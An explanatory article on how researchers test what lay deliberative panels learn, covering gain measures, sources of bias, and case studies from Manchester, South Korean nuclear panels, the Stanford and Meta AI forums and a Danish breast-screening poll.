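# How much technical material lay panelists understand after structured deliberation

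## Lay panels and how their understanding is tested

A lay panel is a group of people without special training in a subject who study it, hear and question experts, deliberate together and give a view. Courts have used one form, the trial jury, for centuries. In the late twentieth century, governments and research groups began to convene other forms on matters such as gene technology in food, nuclear power, electoral reform and climate policy. Because panelists judge a subject that is new to them, both the people who commission panels and the people who distrust them want to know how much panelists understand by the end. The answer also bears on the newer question of whether ordinary people, given time and good advice, could judge the likely outcomes of a technology, or of a plan from an AI system more capable than any human expert.

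Test scores are evidence of how much panelists understand, but drawing conclusions from them about the quality of the panel's verdict takes a further argument. A panel can reach a sound verdict even if its members get half the factual questions wrong, perhaps because they trusted the right expert or because the decision depended on values. A panel of high scorers can also judge badly.

### Four formats

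The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collected records of 289 public deliberations. In *Models of representative deliberative processes*, Česnulaitytė used them to calculate the average size and length of each format. She counted only exercises that a public authority commissioned, with randomly selected members and at least a day of face-to-face discussion. Her averages for three formats appear here alongside the usual practice for trial juries in English-speaking countries.

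| Format | People | Meeting time | Briefing | Contact with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative poll | 226 (range 62 to 669) | 1.6 days | Booklet in advance | Expert panels answer questions from small groups |
| Consensus conference | 16 | 4.0 days | Information pack and preparatory weekends | Panelists choose the questions and witnesses |
| Citizens' assembly | 90 (range 36 to 161) | 18.8 days over 47 weeks | Evidence base, often from an advisory group | Talks and questions; members can ask for more experts |
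| Trial jury | Usually 12, in some courts as few as 6 | Days to months | None in advance | Lawyers examine the witnesses; jurors mostly listen |

The deliberative poll, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin in 1988, is the closest of the four to an ordinary survey. Researchers question a representative sample, send a balanced briefing to those who agree to come, bring them together for a few days and ask them the same questions again at the end. The first one, on crime, took place in Manchester in April 1994. *Considered Opinions*, by Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, gives its timetable. On Friday evening the 301 participants spent 45 minutes on a welcome and a short documentary. On Saturday they talked in small groups for three and a half hours, questioned panels of experts for three, and went back to their groups for another hour. On Sunday they questioned members of parliament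 for two hours and had a last hour in groups. The sessions lasted eleven and a quarter hours in total.

The Danish Board of Technology created the consensus conference in 1987 to involve citizens in assessing new technology. According to *Consensus Conference*, a guide from the British public-participation charity Involve, the panel has 10 to 20 members. They receive a detailed information pack, usually attend two preparatory weekends, and then question experts for about three days in front of press and public before writing a joint report. If both weekends last two full days, a panelist spends about seven days in total, well above Česnulaitytė's average of four.

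A citizens' assembly takes at least ten times as long as the Manchester weekend, since 18.8 days at six or seven working hours a day come to roughly 110 to 130 hours. Assemblies split this time among several subjects; the Irish assembly of 2016 to 2018 considered abortion, ageing, referendums, fixed-term parliaments and climate change. Members hear experts and affected groups, deliberate with trained facilitators and vote on recommendations.

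Trial jurors have the least control over what they learn, and they get no balanced booklet. Two opposing sides choose the experts and question them, though in some courts jurors may submit written questions. The judge explains the law, and the jurors then deliberate alone.

The OECD's *Evaluation Guidelines* (2021) include good-practice principles that call for at least four full days in person if citizens are to make informed recommendations on a complex problem. The average deliberative poll is much shorter, so Česnulaitytė classes it as a way to learn citizens' considered opinions, separately from the formats meant for detailed recommendations. The poll is also the only one of the four formats that by definition includes a questionnaire before and after, which makes its participants by far the easiest to test. Members of a consensus conference are harder to test because they decide for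 themselves what to look into, and a test written beforehand may miss much of what they learned.

### Five things "understanding" can mean

In 2017 the South Korean government asked 471 citizens to spend three days deciding whether work should resume on two nuclear reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6. A panelist in such a process might learn, for example, about the hazard posed by the heat that a reactor gives off after its operators shut it down.

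A panelist might recall the term "decay heat" without knowing what it means. Conceptual knowledge is knowing that an effect exists and what it is, in this case that a reactor keeps producing heat after it is shut down and so still needs cooling. Numerical knowledge is knowing roughly how large or how frequent the effect is. Decay heat is about 6 or 7 percent of full power just after shutdown and less than 1 percent a day later. She might also be able to explain the mechanism, which is that the chain reaction has stopped but the atoms it split left radioactive fragments that heat the fuel as they decay. Lastly, she might predict consequences, such as what happens to the fuel if a flood cuts power to the pumps an hour after shutdown, and whether batteries that last eight hours solve the problem.

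People do not always acquire these in order. An experienced plant operator may predict well from rules of thumb but explain poorly, and many people can recite a mechanism but cannot apply it to a new case. But a panelist who has to predict something unfamiliar will usually need to know both the mechanism and the rough magnitudes, and judging a technology's outcomes is mostly prediction.

Tests for lay panels usually cover only the first items on this list. In Manchester, Luskin and colleagues used eight true-false statements, four about the legal system and four about British politics in general. The legal statements were that British courts can sentence a murderer to death, that Britain has the largest prison population in Western Europe, that its prisoners serving life outnumber those of all the other European Community countries combined, and that a jury can try a case in a local magistrate's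 court. All four test recall. The two about prisoners come close to testing magnitude, but they concern rank, so a participant could get both right while misjudging the number of people in prison by a factor of ten. None of the statements covers why the prison population was so large or what would happen if judges sent fewer people to prison.

Multiple-choice tests can measure conceptual understanding. Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, used such tests to compared 62 introductory physics courses with 6,542 students. In the best known of these tests, the Force Concept Inventory, students choose among predictions of how objects will move, and the wrong options match common mistakes. A test like that takes years to develop, but physics teachers can reuse it every term. Researchers preparing for a single panel on a single subject more often write a handful of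 factual questions, which test recall, some concepts, and, where the options are numbers, magnitudes. To find out whether someone can explain a mechanism, a tester generally has to ask for an explanation and grade it.

The scoring in Manchester also did not separate ignorance from misconception, because a "don't know" and a wrong answer both earned zero. Someone who had never thought about life sentences scored the same on that question as someone who firmly believed Britain has few of them, although the second person might argue from that false belief in the group. Some researchers therefore also record how sure respondents are of each answer.

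### How researchers compute a gain

A panelist's knowledge index is the number or share of test questions she answers correctly. Her knowledge gain is the change in that index between a test before the process and one after it. Luskin and Sood's *Measuring Learning in Informative Processes* describes this gain as the natural measure of learning. Lucky guesses can distort it.

Suppose a question has k options, a share q of the panel knows the answer, and everyone else picks at random. One in k of the guessers will be right, so the share of correct answers is p = q + (1 − q)/k. Solving for q gives the standard correction for guessing:

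$$q = \frac{p - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

In an invented example, 40 percent of a panel answers a four-option question correctly before the process and 70 percent after it. Correcting for guessing lowers the first figure to (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75, or 20 percent, and the second to 60 percent, so the gain rises from 30 points to 40. The raw gain is smaller because panelists who guessed right the first time and knew the answer the second time show no change.

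The correction makes two strong assumptions: that nobody is misinformed, and that everyone who does not know the answer guesses. R-universe's *using guess*, the documentation for a statistical package, notes the first assumption and gives a four-option example in which the corrected share of people who know the answer is only about 6.7 percent. Neither assumption held in Manchester. Before the weekend, 20.3 percent of participants correctly answered the true-false item about life sentences. Random guessing would have yielded 50 percent, and the formula returns an impossible minus 59 percent. Many people must have said "don't know" or believed the opposite. A tester who has recorded the "don't knows" separately can subtract 1/(k − 1) of the wrong answers from the right ones, which accounts for people who decline to guess but not for misconceptions.

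The size of the adjustment for guessing matters when comparing studies. The standard correction multiplies every gain by k/(k − 1), where k is the number of answer options, so it adds a third with four options and doubles the gain on true-false items. In *Guessing and Forgetting*, Cor and Sood (2016) built a more flexible model that assumes people do not lose knowledge over a short period. When they applied it to data from deliberative polls, their estimates of learning rose by only about 13 percent. The standard correction would have added more, plausibly because many people who do not know an answer admit it when they can.

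A second adjustment deals with different starting points. A panel that begins at 90 percent cannot gain 30 points. Hake's normalized gain divides the actual gain by the largest possible one:

$$g = \frac{\text{post} - \text{pre}}{1 - \text{pre}}$$

In the invented example, g = (0.70 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), which is 50 percent. The corrected scores give (0.60 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), also 50 percent. The two results always match because the correction divides both the numerator and the denominator by 1 − 1/k, which cancels. Normalized gain is therefore unaffected by this kind of guessing, as long as the assumptions behind the correction hold.

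McKagan, Sayre and Madsen (2016), in *Normalized gain*, report that physics teachers consider normalized gains below 0.3 small and those above 0.7 large. They also point out that researchers calculate the figure in two ways, often without saying which. Some average the scores before calculating the gain, while others calculate each person's gain and then average the gains. If one panelist rises from 20 to 60 percent while another stays at 80, averaging the scores first gives a rise from 50 to 70 percent and a normalized gain of 0.4. The individual gains are 0.5 and zero, which average 0.25. The difference between the two methods is usually small in a large class but may not be in a consensus conference with 16 people.

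Hake hoped that normalized gain would not depend on a class's starting score, but researchers have since disagreed about whether it does. McKagan and colleagues cite one study in which better-prepared classes had higher normalized gains and a later meta-analysis that found no such link. *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016) concludes that the measure favours groups with higher initial scores and recommends Cohen's d instead, which is the gain divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Normalized gain also doesn't show how much lay panelists understand at the end, because a gain of 50 percent can mean a rise from 10 to 55 percent or from 90 to 95 percent. Judging their final understanding requires the final score and the test questions.

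### What distorts the scores

A tester can make almost any panel look well or badly informed by choosing easier or harder questions. Easy questions also leave little room for improvement, which is called a ceiling effect. In Manchester, 85 percent of participants already knew that British courts could not impose a death sentence, and this was the only legal item on which the score did not rise (it fell to 79.7 percent). Luskin and colleagues add that someone who gets all seven of their usable items right might know 1 percent of the subject or 10 percent, and the test cannot show anything more she learns. They argue that because people who already know a lot tend to learn faster, those who learn most may appear to learn least. When they looked at who changed their minds, they therefore used the final score alone as a proxy for learning. That works only if people with high final scores learned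 a lot that weekend. A retired magistrate who already knew the answers would be counted as having learned a lot even if he had learned nothing.

Repeated testing, by contrast, raises scores, because people remember questions, look up the answers, or notice the relevant facts when they come up. In *Relating Question Type to Panel Conditioning*, Toepoel, Das and van Soest gave nine questions to 981 experienced survey panel members and 2,809 newcomers. Experience affected answers to knowledge questions but had no detectable effect on questions about attitudes, behaviour or personal facts. *Nonparametric tests of panel conditioning and attrition bias* analysed repeated questions in two household panels, separating the effect of retesting from that of people leaving the panel, and found the same result. Before-and-after comparisons are therefore fairly safe for opinions but least reliable for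 knowledge, and deliberative polls use one questionnaire to measure both.

Dropout can raise a group's average score even if nobody learns anything. Suppose 100 people take the first test and average 50 percent. The 60 who stay to the end averaged 60 percent on that test, and the 40 who leave averaged 35. If nobody learns anything, the average on the second test will be 60 percent, an apparent gain of ten points. Researchers avoid this error by comparing only people who took both tests, which McKagan and colleagues call matched data. But the people who stay may still be unusual. The Manchester team interviewed 869 people, of whom 301 attended. On five of the eight knowledge items, those who attended had been 7 to 11 points more likely to know the answer than those who did not. The team considers these differences modest and notes that a better-informed group has less room to gain. The group's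 final score probably also overstates how well the general public would do.

When the person who writes the test questions works from the same briefing booklet that panelists receive, a high score shows that panelists retained what was in the booklet. Panelists who don't retain this material have little to deliberate with, but a high score is much weaker evidence that they understand the rest of the subject or would notice if the booklet left something out. A test with no connection to the briefing, however, would miss most of what the process taught. A fairer test would mix items from the briefing with new cases to which the same ideas apply, and scores would be reported separately for each.

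### What a control group can separate

Panelists' scores may rise for reasons other than the panel, such as news coverage of the subject or what they learned from taking the first test. Suppose researchers recruit people willing to attend and randomly assign them to three groups. The first group joins the panel, and its score rises from 40 to 70 percent. The second stays at home and takes both tests, and its score rises from 40 to 46. The third stays at home, takes only the final test and scores 42. Because assignment was random, the third group would probably also have started at about 40, so outside events account for 2 points. The second group scored 4 points higher than the third, which is the effect of taking the first test. The remaining 24 of the first group's 30 points are the effect of the panel.

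Real studies seldom have all three groups. The Manchester study had no randomly assigned control group, but its general political items served as a rough check. Scores on these stayed flat (50.3 percent before, 48.8 after, leaving out one trick question) while the legal index rose from 53.3 to 71.4 percent, so a general improvement in test-taking is an unlikely explanation. The comparison does not rule out that the first interview, followed by weeks of looking forward to a televised weekend on crime, prompted people to read about the subject.

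Later deliberative polls used two kinds of what *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues) calls quasi-control groups. Some researchers reinterview people from the original sample who declined to attend. This controls for both news coverage and the effect of taking the test twice, but people who declined may care less about the subject. Other researchers question a fresh random sample at about the time the event ends. This controls for news coverage, but the apparent gain still includes any effect of retesting. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues) reports on America in One Room, a national poll with more than 500 participants and a control group that answered the same questions before and after.

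A control group that does nothing cannot show which part of the process caused a change. Fishkin (2007), in *Deliberative polling*, describes a poll with an additional questionnaire on arrival. The change from the first questionnaire to the last reflects the whole process, including reading and talking at home, while the change from arrival to the end reflects only the weekend. In New Haven, Connecticut, Farrar and colleagues randomly assigned half the participants to discuss the local airport first and the other half to discuss sharing tax revenue between towns. Everyone answered the questionnaire again before switching subjects, so each half served as a control group that had received the same invitation, briefing and earlier questions as the other. The study measured attitudes, but the design would suit a knowledge test equally well. For *Means, Motive, & Opportunity in Becoming Informed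 about Politics*, researchers randomly assigned willing people to a discussion session of about an hour, to information only, or to neither, so discussion can be compared with reading.

### Self-reported learning

Many organisers ask panelists whether they learned instead of testing them. The OECD guidelines include "perceived knowledge gains by members" as a criterion and recommend a survey of members as the minimum evaluation. DemNext's *Assembly Member Questionnaire* reproduces the survey for organisers of citizens' assemblies. Members rate from 0 to 10 how much clearer their understanding of the issue became, whether they gained arguments for their own opinion, and how well they understood the concerns of others. They also rate how informed they feel about a list of relevant issues, and organisers can ask that question at the start as well as at the end.

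These ratings measure how much panelists feel they have learned, which may differ from how much they actually learned. A panelist who picks up a misconception from a fluent speaker will also report that the issue became clearer. One who discovers how much she had overlooked may rate herself less informed at the end than at the start, even if she learned more than anyone else. Politeness probably raises the ratings too. The ratings are still the standard measure. The OECD does advise evaluators to balance subjective measures with objective ones, and a note in the questionnaire suggests a few optional factual questions before and after the deliberation.

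The survey is more useful for finding out where a process failed. One question is whether the speakers' evidence was easy or hard to understand. The three substantive answers are that it was easy from the beginning, that it was hard at first but much of it became clearer, and that all of it stayed hard. If a third of the members choose the last answer, the organisers have learned something about their speakers that a short factual test could easily miss. None of the answers fits a member who followed the talk on costs but got lost in the one on risk.

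## Knowledge gains in deliberative polls

Most of the before-and-after scores for lay panels come from deliberative polls, since participants in every poll answer a questionnaire before and after deliberating. In *Deliberation and Learning*, Luskin and Fishkin pooled data from 22 polls. They report that many participants learn a lot about the issue, and that those who know the most at the end account for a disproportionate share of the shift in the group's opinion.

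### Who learns, and what learning does to opinions

Earlier analyses of these polls had used learning only to explain why people change their minds. Luskin and Fishkin examined what explains the learning itself. They considered each participant's initial interest and knowledge, how extreme their opinions were, whether they read the briefing, and their age, race and gender. They also considered how much the other members of the small group knew, how widely the group disagreed, and whether the poll took place online or in person.

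Participants deliberate in small groups, so their answers are not independent pieces of evidence. If one member is a nurse, for example, everyone in that group may do better on a question about hospitals. Luskin and Fishkin therefore used a hierarchical model, which treats participants as members of small groups and small groups as parts of a poll, so that differences between groups are not mistaken for differences between people.

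The finding about opinions concerns net change, which is the movement of the group as a whole, rather than gross change, which counts everyone who moves. If ten people switch from supporting a policy to opposing it and ten others switch the opposite way, the gross change is twenty people and the net change is zero. The less informed participants may therefore have changed their minds just as often as the better informed, with more of their changes cancelling out. The finding also doesn't establish that learning changed the opinions of the better informed, some of whom already knew the subject and may simply follow arguments more easily.

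*The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* (Sanders 2012) examines knowledge gains at Europolis, a three-day poll on immigration and climate change that brought 348 people from across the European Union to a hotel outside Brussels in May 2009. Participants answered the same knowledge questions about the two issues and EU institutions at recruitment, on arrival, at the end of the event and again in August. A control group of 729 people, from a separate representative sample, answered only in April and August. Comparing the groups can therefore show whether participants still knew more than other people two months later, but not how much of the rise over the weekend came from seeing the same questions for the third time.

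Europolis participants became more liberal on immigration, greener on climate and more favourable to the EU, while the control group did not. Sanders set out two rival predictions about the role of knowledge in these shifts. The first is that learning about politics makes people more tolerant and cosmopolitan, so the participants who learned the most should have moved furthest in that direction. The second, from the political scientist John Zaller, is that new knowledge strengthens people's existing beliefs. Supporters and opponents of immigration would then both become surer of their views, and the two effects would roughly cancel out in a mixed group.

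Sanders found that neither prediction satisfactorily explained the changes. Nor did the quality of the discussions, pressure to conform, the influence of experts and politicians, or the possibility that unusually persuadable people had agreed to come. His result is compatible with Luskin and Fishkin's, because a high final score is not the same as a large gain. But it means that when a panel learns a lot and changes its mind, the learning may not have caused the change.

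### Nuclear power in South Korea

The 2017 panel on the Shin-Gori 5 and 6 reactors (also spelled Shin-Kori) had far more time to study than the participants in Manchester or Brussels. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of public-participation projects, the organising committee surveyed 20,000 people, found 5,981 who were interested, and randomly selected 500 of them from groups defined partly by their opinion of the reactors. The 471 who stayed to the end spent 33 days on the process, ending with a three-day meeting.

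The committee mailed each participant a 70-page sourcebook about two weeks before that meeting. The committee wrote the chapters on the procedure and on the science and history of nuclear power, and each side wrote one chapter of arguments. Nuclear experts checked every number in the book, but nobody reviewed the arguments that contained no numbers. Participants could also watch 11 online lectures, which had a participation rate of 92 percent, and put questions to experts from both sides.

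The meeting had four sessions, on general arguments, safety and the environment, economics, and the final decision. In each session, the two sides gave presentations, groups of nine or ten talked for 60 minutes, and everyone met again for questions. A group of ten had six minutes per person, including the time needed to agree on one question for each side. Many participants complained that the discussions were too short. The experts then had two minutes to answer each question, which is enough to explain that a reactor still needs cooling after shutdown, but probably not to work through what happens when the pumps lose power.

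Of the panelists, 59.5 percent voted to resume construction, though 53.2 percent wanted the country to use less nuclear power in the long run. Kim, Lee and Ngumo (2019), in *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation*, report that about 130 people were undecided before the three-day meeting and about 13 after it.

*How deliberation changes public opinions on nuclear energy* (2020), a study of people who switched sides, finds that the effect of learning depended on which side they were moving toward, and that learning through deliberation deepened political divides over nuclear energy. These findings are close to what Zaller's theory predicts. An organiser therefore cannot treat disagreement at the end of a panel as a sign that people failed to learn.

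The timing of the last questionnaire is another problem, since participants filled it in soon after hearing a closing presentation from each side. Kim and Yim (2018), in *Compensation to Local Residents*, analysed what participants wrote when the final survey asked what the government should do next. Local people, companies and land came up 189 times, behind only nuclear power itself and renewable energy. The materials had covered compensation for residents in only one sentence, about five seconds of a single online lecture. But just before the survey, a speaker for the campaign against the reactors had described residents near another plant, Wolseong, who were contaminated with tritium and demanding relocation. Kim and Yim conclude that recency bias, the tendency to give too much weight to what one heard last, shaped the answers.

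Their own counts only partly support this. In 71 of the 189 local answers, the largest group, participants asked for compensation for residents if the government cancelled the project, and in another 26 they asked for the same for local companies. The speech was about the harm that working plants do to their neighbours, and a participant could easily have worked out without it that cancelling a half-built project takes jobs and income from local people. Still, anyone who tests a panel within hours of the last presentation will record some knowledge that fades, which is a good reason to ask again two months later, as the Europolis team did.

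In 2020 another South Korean government committee convened two panels on spent nuclear fuel, and for these it published scores on individual questions. One panel consisted of 145 residents of the area around Wolseong. They spent three weeks on whether the plant should build more MACSTOR units, which are concrete structures that store used fuel and cool it with air. Without them, three reactors faced shutdown. Moon, in *Wolseong Nuclear Plant Avoids Shutdown*, a report for the newspaper *Asia Economy*, gives the results as percentages, which correspond to whole numbers of residents:

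| Question about | First survey, 27 June | Second survey, 18 July | Third survey, 19 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fuel | 88 correct (60.7%) | 112 (77.2%) | 123 (84.8%) |
| Method of temporary storage | 66 correct (45.5%) | 126 (86.9%) | 126 (86.9%) |

These are large gains, and most of them came before the residents met for their final two-day discussion. Support for the new storage units rose at the same time, from 58.6 to 81.4 percent, mainly because 35 of the 48 residents who had been unsure came to favour them. At the end, only 11 residents were unsure, but 19 still missed the basic question about how the plant stores fuel, so at least 8 took a side on the units without being able to answer it. At least 11 took a side without being able to answer the question on nuclear fuel.

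The other panel considered what the country should do with its spent fuel. The committee surveyed 20,009 people and selected 549, who attended an orientation, studied online and took part in two rounds of discussion over about three months. Moon, in *Review Committee Concludes on "Centralized Interim Storage and Disposal"*, reports that the share who correctly answered a question about energy imports rose from 48.2 percent in the first survey to 68.5 percent in the fourth. Almost a third still missed it, although it was about the country's energy supply in general, not the harder subject of storing radioactive waste.

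Participants' own ratings were much higher than these scores. On that panel, 96.1 percent found the materials helpful and 92.6 percent found the expert presentations helpful. Support for combining a central interim store with permanent disposal also rose, from 38.9 percent in the second survey to 63.6 percent in the fourth.

The committee presented all three questions as examples of how well its process had worked. It had a reason to pick questions on which scores rose a lot, so they probably overstate how much the panels learned. Moon reports no control-group scores for either panel, and the residents near Wolseong had other reasons to learn about the plant that summer because its future was controversial locally.

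### Artificial intelligence

The Stanford and Meta forum of October 2023 is more fully documented, because its organisers published every question and score. Meta wanted to know what principles should guide AI chatbots' interactions with users. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran the poll online over a weekend with 1,545 people from four countries: the United States, Germany, Brazil and Spain. Each country held its own discussions in its own language. Software moderated the small groups by managing the speaker queue, prompting quiet members to talk and moving everyone through the agenda. Between discussions, expert panels answered the groups' questions.

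The agenda was crowded. It contained 38 proposals on matters such as whether chatbots should seem human, whether they may offend people and whether users may have romantic relationships with them. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, also report five knowledge questions, which participants answered before and after. The briefing materials contained all the answers. Here are the questions, two of them reworded, with the percentage of participants who answered correctly before and after the forum:

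| Question | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which of the following is a way of using AI chatbots?" | 39.8 → 45.2 | 40.2 → 45.1 | 59.8 → 63.0 | 69.1 → 76.0 |
| "What are some of the challenges of using AI chatbots?" | 23.1 → 26.3 | 30.8 → 43.4 | 33.4 → 46.6 | 51.2 → 63.4 |
| Choose the "accurate definition of how AI chatbots work" | 38.2 → 36.5 | 43.9 → 49.4 | 40.5 → 46.8 | 29.5 → 37.3 |
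| "What does it mean when AI chatbots have hallucinations?" | 25.3 → 32.7 | 39.5 → 60.0 | 29.1 → 45.5 | 34.0 → 49.6 |
| Choose the type of data that large language models learn from | 22.9 → 27.3 | 27.7 → 41.3 | 12.9 → 21.2 | 19.5 → 24.4 |
| Average of the five | 29.9 → 33.6 | 36.4 → 47.8 | 35.1 → 44.6 | 40.7 → 50.1 |

Participants learned most about hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact, with an average gain of 15 points across the four countries. That question asks for the meaning of one memorable word, and someone who has heard a single good example can probably answer it. The average gain was smallest, at 4.5 points, on the question about how chatbots work, the only one of the five that touches on a mechanism. In Brazil the score on it fell by 1.7 points, though with 336 participants this could easily be chance. None of the questions asks about a quantity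 or what a chatbot would do in a new situation.

The hardest question was about training data, the huge amounts of text that the large language models behind these chatbots learn from. At the end, 59 percent of the Germans and 73 to 79 percent of participants elsewhere missed it. Yet the forum also asked them which sources chatbots should draw on, and someone who thinks a chatbot looks up each answer will understand that proposal differently from someone who knows how a model learns.

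Some of the low scores may be due to the test's format. Chang and colleagues distinguish questions with one correct answer from those on which every option was partly correct. On the question about challenges, participants had to select all the answers that applied. Someone who knows a fair amount can still be marked wrong on questions like these.

Participants could also answer "don't know". On the questions with a single correct answer, gains coincided with fewer "don't know" answers, which Chang and colleagues take as a sign that participants were acquiring new knowledge and not necessarily replacing false beliefs. That is plausible, but people who have just spent a weekend on a subject may also be more willing to guess. Several gains in the table are five points or less, which is how much a group's score would rise on average if a fifth of its members switched from "don't know" to a random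 choice among four options.

The forum had a control group of 1,108 people who had also expressed interest in taking part and who completed both questionnaires. Chang and colleagues use this group to check changes in opinion, but their chapter on knowledge gives scores only for participants. Readers therefore cannot tell how much of the gain came from retaking the test or from the heavy news coverage of chatbots in late 2023. Even with control scores, the comparison could be biased, because only 39 percent of the people invited to the forum took part, and they may have been more interested in the subject than the controls, who only had to answer a second survey.

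Some of the learning may also have come from trying the technology. The share of participants who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose by 7 to 12 percentage points between the two questionnaires. But chatbot use is a poor predictor of knowledge about chatbots. The Brazilians used them the most of the four groups and had the lowest average score on both questionnaires.

Brazil had the smallest average gain, 3.7 points, compared with 9.5 in Spain and the United States and 11.4 in Germany. Schooling may be part of the reason, since only 23 percent of the Brazilian participants had any university-level education, compared with 54 percent in Spain and 68 percent in the United States. Differences in translation could also matter. The Brazilians nevertheless gave the event the highest ratings of the four countries, so judging success by those ratings would have ranked the group that learned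 the least first.

The forum changed some beliefs that its organisers counted as opinions. One was that chatbots replicate biases in their training data, which is a fairly important factual matter. Agreement with this statement rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States but by only 3.9 in Germany and 2.9 in Brazil. The Germans gained the most on the five-question test but changed little on this statement, so a different choice of questions could have changed the ranking of the countries.

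Participants also became more likely to take a position. Before the forum, 13.3 percent of the German participants had no opinion on whether informed users should be free to use chatbots however they like, including for romance. Afterwards, only 4.6 percent had no opinion, though 40 percent still could not identify what a hallucination was. People may not need to know what a hallucination is to judge a question about romance, which depends largely on values, but that knowledge matters more for a proposal about where chatbots should get their information.

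The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (April 2025) describes a forum held a year later, in October 2024, on AI agents, which can act for a user as well as answer questions. Nearly 900 people took part in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and another 1,033 served as controls. Participants discussed how proactive agents should be and when they should ask for consent. The five questions from 2023 would have covered little of this. Anyone testing panels on AI has to keep writing new questions, which makes it hard to tell whether a later panel understood its subject better than an earlier one.

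### How much participants still miss

Normalized gain, the share of the possible improvement that a group achieves, can be used to roughly compare these polls with the one in Manchester. The Korean figures are for single questions, while the others are averages over four or five questions.

| Poll and test | Time | Before | After | Still missed | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester, four legal questions | One weekend | 53.3% | 71.4% | 28.6% | 0.39 |
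| Wolseong, nuclear fuel | Three weeks | 60.7% | 84.8% | 15.2% | 0.61 |
| Wolseong, storage method | Three weeks | 45.5% | 86.9% | 13.1% | 0.76 |
| Korean spent-fuel panel, energy imports | Three months | 48.2% | 68.5% | 31.5% | 0.39 |
| AI forum, Brazil | One weekend | 29.9% | 33.6% | 66.4% | 0.05 |
| AI forum, Germany | One weekend | 36.4% | 47.8% | 52.2% | 0.18 |
| AI forum, Spain | One weekend | 35.1% | 44.6% | 55.4% | 0.15 |
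| AI forum, United States | One weekend | 40.7% | 50.1% | 49.9% | 0.16 |

Among the five groups that took a test of several questions, the median gain after a weekend of deliberation was 9.5 points and the median final score was 48 percent. But four of those groups took the same test on AI, so these figures depend heavily on how hard that test was. Manchester's participants did much better on questions about crime, a subject people hear about in the news all their lives, and their true-false questions were also easier to guess.

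The Wolseong residents scored highest, but they differed from the others in several ways. They had three weeks, lived near the plant, and had a single narrow decision to make. The committee also chose which of their scores to publish. Time alone cannot explain the difference, because the national panel on spent fuel had about three months and ended with a lower score on its published question.

These figures describe the average participant, but a discussion group can know more than its average member. Only 21 percent of the Spanish participants answered the question on training data correctly at the end of the AI forum. About nine in ten randomly chosen groups of ten would include at least one person who answered correctly (1 − 0.79^10 ≈ 0.91), though some of those people would have guessed. The other members, most of whom would not know the answer, would still have to recognise that this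 person was right.

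## Concepts learned, numbers missed and misconceptions that remain

No question at the AI forum was about a quantity. A Danish deliberative poll on breast cancer screening tested concepts and numbers separately, and its organisers published the score on every question. Screening suits such a test because judging a programme means weighing how often it helps against how often it harms.

Denmark offers every woman aged 50 to 69 a free mammogram (a breast X-ray) every two years, hoping to find cancers early enough to prevent deaths. Some women get a false positive, meaning the X-ray looks suspicious but further tests find no cancer. They go through a period of worry and perhaps an unnecessary biopsy.

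Overdiagnosis is a more serious harm and harder to grasp. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause trouble in a woman's lifetime. Doctors cannot yet tell these from the dangerous ones, so they treat them all. An overdiagnosed woman does have cancer, but she goes through treatment she did not need and will probably believe that screening saved her life.

### A video and five hours of deliberation

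*Using a Deliberative Poll on breast cancer screening* (Jensen, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) describes how 89 adults studied breast cancer screening in September 2020. The panel closely matched the Danish population aged 18 to 70, including in its support for screening. Beforehand, 89 percent strongly agreed that women should be invited. Panelists received a 20-minute video made for the poll and a fact sheet with its main points and figures. Nine in ten said they had watched the video at least twice by the time they took the second test. They then spent five hours online on a Sunday, partly in groups of eight led mostly by schoolteachers, and partly in joint sessions where a doctor, an anthropologist and a health economist answered their questions but gave no talks.

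Panelists answered the same 13 questions at recruitment, after the video, at the end of the day and a month later. Jensen and colleagues defined a high level of knowledge as more than two-thirds correct, or at least nine questions. The share of panelists at that level rose from 1 percent at recruitment to 56 percent after the video and did not change significantly during the deliberation. A month later, panelists had lost some of their new knowledge but kept most of it.

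So panelists learned the facts from the video, and five hours of discussion and expert answers added little that the test could measure. The discussion and answers may still have been useful. The test covered the video and fact sheet, so it didn't measure anything else panelists learned from the health economist, and 68 percent of panelists said the sessions with the experts had influenced their opinions the most. The poll had no control group, and some of the rise in scores may come from repeated testing, though Jensen and colleagues reasonably think the rise is too large for that to be the main cause.

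### The scores on each question

Nine of the questions tested conceptual knowledge and four tested numerical knowledge. For the numerical questions, panelists had to imagine 1,000 women aged 50 to 69 over 20 years and write down a number. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, at recruitment and after deliberation, for the 84 panelists who began with a view on whether Denmark should stop, continue or expand screening. The other five were undecided at the start.

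| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Conceptual** | | |
| Screening is for women without symptoms | 68 | 81 |
| Not all breast cancers cause illness | 55 | 93 |
| Screening reduces breast cancer deaths | 95 | 90 |
| Screening increases breast cancer diagnoses | 70 | 90 |
| Screening leads to unnecessary treatment for some women | 15 | 91 |
| Screening will not find every breast cancer | 59 | 91 |
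| What a false positive is | 40 | 62 |
| Why more years with a diagnosis can be a harm | 22 | 86 |
| Which measure shows the benefit of screening | 52 | 73 |
| **Numerical** | | |
| Deaths from breast cancer without screening | 13 | 21 |
| Deaths from breast cancer with screening | 15 | 30 |
| Women overdiagnosed | 9 | 21 |
| Women with a false positive | 7 | 34 |

The average conceptual score rose from 53 to 84 percent and the average numerical score from 11 to 27 percent, which are normalized gains of 0.66 and 0.17. The contrast is sharpest for overdiagnosis. The share of these panelists who recognised that screening leads to unnecessary treatment rose from 15 percent before the poll to 91 percent afterwards, but only 21 percent could then say roughly how many women were treated unnecessarily.

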